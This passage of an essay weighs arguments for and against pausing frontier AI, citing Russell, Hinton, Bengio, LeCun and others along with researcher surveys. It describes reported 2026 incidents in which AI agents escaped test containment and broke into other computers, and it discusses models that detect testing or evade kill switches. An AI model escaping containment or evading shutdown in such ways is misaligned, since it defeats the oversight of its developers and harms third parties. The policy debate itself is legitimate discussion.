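Stuart Russell objected to Amodei's pacing proposal for a different reason. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) summarizes his September article for *The Guardian*, in which he argued that what matters is whether a system is safe, however long that takes to establish. He noted that an aircraft may enter service only after it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if this takes more than a year. He compared pacing to a policy under which Boeing launches a new plane every year and hopes to finish the tests in time.

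Hinton wants a similar system, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers would have to present evidence of safety and undergo an independent assessment before releasing a frontier model, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). At present, companies release a model first and the public then discovers the problems.

Neither man was asking for a moratorium, but an approval system could amount to one, because no new model would reach the market if no developer could prove its model safe. A company with a safe design, however, could go ahead immediately, without waiting for governments to end a general pause.

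The weakness of the comparison is that regulators know how to test planes and drugs, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will stay under control, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. Engineers understand why wings fail, and drug trials count outcomes that doctors can observe. On Russell's reasoning, the lack of such a test for AI is a good argument for holding models back. It is also a good argument for spending much more on test methods, which a licensing law would give companies a strong reason to do.

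An approval system that covers only releases would miss accidents inside the laboratory. Bengio's proposal in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* avoids this gap by asking developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy.

### No slowdown at all

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about extinction. He blames the summer's incidents on incompetence. He said the agents did what their developers had asked, and the test environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, also quotes him calling the incidents "totally preventable".

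In Seoul on October 12, Yann LeCun argued against slowing down AI development. He said current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. He expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful machine will appear overnight. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

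LeCun is right that better containment would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its containment afterward, and within about a month another agent found a way out. If the leading companies can't reliably build a closed test environment, that is a reason to worry about their next model, whoever is to blame. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is also large, because an AI system needs software skills to attack computers and to help design its successor. Both he and Russell compare AI to aircraft, but aircraft are safe partly because regulators can ground them.

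Andrew Ng's objections are more practical. In 2023 he called the proposed six-month pause a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could enforce it, that governments should not halt technologies they don't understand, and that better models would help people in education and health care. The first objection is weaker today, since most supporters of a pause now want governments to enforce it.

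Mark Zuckerberg, whose company would have to slow down, thinks market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards. In *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026), he argues that companies have a strong reason to fix misalignment because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. This incentive works for faults that customers notice, but less well when the victim isn't a customer, as at Hugging Face. Liability also stops deterring a company once the possible damage exceeds everything it owns, and after a real catastrophe there might be no court in which to sue. Bengio wants compulsory liability insurance, which would at least make companies pay for some of the risk in advance.

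### The case for present harms

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender don't fit on this scale, because they reject the assumption that powerful machine minds are the main danger. The 2023 pause letter cited their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which had warned about the costs and biases of large language models. Within days, they and two of their co-authors published a reply criticizing the letter for hype. They said attention should go to how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a huge scale, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media and document their training data, and holding them responsible for what they release.

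Their best argument is that these harms have known victims and legislators can act without agreeing on a forecast. Johnson traces many such disputes among researchers to a disagreement about whether it makes sense to evaluate a model apart from the people and institutions around it. In Gebru and Bender's view, a question like "how likely is the AI to kill us?" leaves out the companies that make the decisions.

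However, rules about labels and training data would not have stopped OpenAI's agents during an internal test. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility needs other rules as well. The two camps still have more in common than their tone suggests. Gebru and Bender, like Russell and Hinton, want companies to bear the burden of making their products safe. In his UN speech, Bengio named concentration of power as one of three global threats.

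### Hinton, Bengio and Russell since 2023

Hinton's view on slowing AI development has changed more than his view on stopping it. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he said he had not signed the pause letter because people in China would carry on if Americans stopped. According to Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, he joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, saying that the risk of losing control was significant and that experts were guessing at the odds.

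That same week, a US senator tried to fast-track a bill that would give the government power to shut down dangerous AI, but one Republican colleague blocked it. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reported that Hinton told CNN such a kill switch would not work in the long run, presumably because AI systems could become clever enough to avoid being switched off.

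In the October interview that Huxiu described, Hinton said AI was too useful in science, medicine and education, and too profitable, to stop. He had used GPT to try out an algorithm he thought of 30 years earlier, and got results within minutes instead of a week. He had also just briefed a group of US senators, which left him slightly more optimistic, though he noted that the senators who came were the ones who already cared. He has also said, in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*, that humanity might have been better off "never developing it". That regret is compatible with thinking that regulation is the only realistic choice left.

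Bengio's views have changed the most. He says he avoided thinking about the risks for years. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he wrote in October 2026, in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*. ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, a figure Scher and colleagues quote.

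In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told AFP that humanity was "losing control" and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). A week later he told the Security Council about the companies: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." But he added that nobody should count on them to do so. In October he wrote, "We need to slow down. No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." In November he again warned that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

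He did not call for a moratorium in the speech or the October letter. Taken literally, though, his refusal to accept any level of risk would rule out frontier AI altogether, because no developer can show that a risk is zero. His other proposals, licenses and insurance, are more moderate because they manage risk without eliminating it. His own nonprofit, LawZero, aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and in the letter he urges researchers to leave the frontier companies and join efforts like it.

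Russell's position has changed the least. Throughout, his policy has been roughly that developers must prove a system is safe before anyone uses it. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems should have a kill switch that must be activated if they break into other computers or copy themselves. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into other computers. In February 2026 he compared the heads of the AI companies to people playing "Russian roulette" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Since the summer, he has used the employees' letter to argue that concern about catastrophe is not a fringe view (summarized in AInauten's *Experts are warning*).

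### How likely is a catastrophe?

The published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and time periods. Irving gives a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, without specifying a date. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only the next decade. Amodei has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization, an outcome that could leave most people alive. The highest estimate, 99.9%, comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

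Hinton's remark about guessing applies to all of these, because nobody has a record of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. In his November essay, Amodei also objects to picturing AI as a throw of "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether to pause, since Krueger could agree with him and say that the best choice is to stop.

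Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what AI is. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people control, and the other as an agent that might escape control. The experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the ideas behind that worry. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would find it useful to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. LeCun knows that argument well and rejects it, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain every skeptic's view.

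### Does safety research need stronger models?

If researchers can make AI safe only by studying or using more powerful AI, a pause would stop the safety research it was meant to allow time for. This argument has two versions, which lead to different conclusions.

The first argument is that researchers need stronger models to study. Amodei used it to explain why a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. But he also says that today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so the argument has weakened as models have improved. If AI companies stopped large training runs tomorrow, their safety teams would have years of work to do on their existing systems.

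In the second version, researchers need stronger models as assistants. Pachocki argues that making future AI safe takes more powerful AI, and Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope their models will work out how to make it safe. This is a more serious argument against a long pause, because people might never solve the problem without AI's help. But an AI able to do alignment research could probably do capabilities research too, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin. Researchers would also have to trust the AI's advice on how to control systems like itself.

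Executives at both companies say that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better but can do more damage when they fail. If so, average behavior is a bad measure of safety, because a model that fails half as often but does ten times the harm each time is five times as dangerous.

Pachocki concludes that companies should continue more slowly. His argument supports this better than it supports continuing at full speed, because an assistant that produces safety ideas faster than people can check them isn't much help.

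### Would delay cost lives?

Amodei draws on personal experience to make this objection in his September essay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay would lead to many deaths.

About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, so that 62 million people would die because of a year's delay. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion. By this rough calculation, the delay would save more of the people now alive than it would lose if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points. If AI prevented only one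 death in ten, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

For someone who puts the risk at 5%, a year's delay would have to remove about 15% of that risk to be worthwhile in the generous case, and 1.5% in the modest one. Irving, who puts the risk at 50%, would need a much smaller relative reduction. LeCun would never find the delay worthwhile. The lost benefits are real, but they are a decisive argument against a pause only for people who already think the risk is tiny or that a pause wouldn't reduce it.

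A pause need not give up all the benefits of AI either. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, argues in *Stop!* (2026) that specialized models can save lives without superintelligence, and that society has barely begun to use the AI it has. Hendrycks similarly said that the frontier companies other than Google have very few people working on health care, sometimes one or none, because most of their revenue comes from coding. Still, general-purpose models also help medical researchers, as Hinton's experiment with GPT suggests for his own field, and a pause would delay better models.

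The calculation reverses if a pause raises the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead, since people would then lose both the benefits and some of their safety. In 2023, Christiano worried that a pause in the West alone could do this. Bengio rejects the argument because he thinks neither the United States nor China, nor any company, is ready to build such systems safely. If he is right, it matters much less who builds them first.

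### What surveys of researchers measure

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. Its 2022 survey had 738 respondents who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In autumn 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 authors from six leading venues, with a response rate of about 15%. In one version of a question, respondents gave the probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean.

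*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Scher and colleagues cite 38%, which comes from a question that assumed AI would one day outperform people at every task. A campaigner who says "half" would be as accurate as a skeptic who says "a little over a third".

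The results also depend heavily on who answers. Before anyone spoke at a public event at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience nearly the same question, and the average answer was 50.5%. People who spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are not typical, and the same may be true, to a lesser degree, of researchers who fill in a long questionnaire about the future of AI.

Other surveys, of what researchers worry about most, have led to very different headlines. In April 2026 *Nature* reported that 3% of AI researchers named extinction as their top worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who chose the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5%. These choices also didn't match the experts' judgments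 of severity. For example, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

| Survey | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Probability of extinction or a similar loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Best speed of AI progress for humanity over the next five years | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 38% |
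| *Prioritization of Risks*, 2026 | Three most worrying risks up to 2030 | Weapons and cyberattacks 26.8% |
| *Nature*, April 2026 | Top worry | Extinction 3% |

These numbers are consistent with one another. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity, but considers cyberattacks nearly certain within two years. She may well name cyberattacks as her top worry, and she might also oppose a moratorium because she expects China to ignore it. A colleague who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might support one, as James Koppel did in 2023, because he considers even that much unacceptable. Estimating the probability of a risk is different from ranking worries, and support for a pause also depends on whether the person thinks it would work and what its downsides would be.

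The question about speed comes closest to the policy debate, and researchers were almost evenly split on it. But it was about the pace of progress in general, not a halt, and they answered it almost three years before the break-in at Hugging Face. Field's survey offered more definite choices about when to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), from "never" through "eventually, but not soon" to as fast as possible. Somebody who answers "not soon" is closer to supporting a pause than somebody who only gives a high probability of doom.

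Polls of the public don't measure researchers' views, but they may matter more to legislators. In spring 2023, polls found that most American adults supported the six-month pause. In a 2025 Live Science poll of its readers, 46% wanted to stop AI development because of existential risk, but the respondents were self-selected. Hendrycks believes that November's midterm elections showed how strongly voters feel about AI, and that politicians in Washington can now discuss a pause openly.
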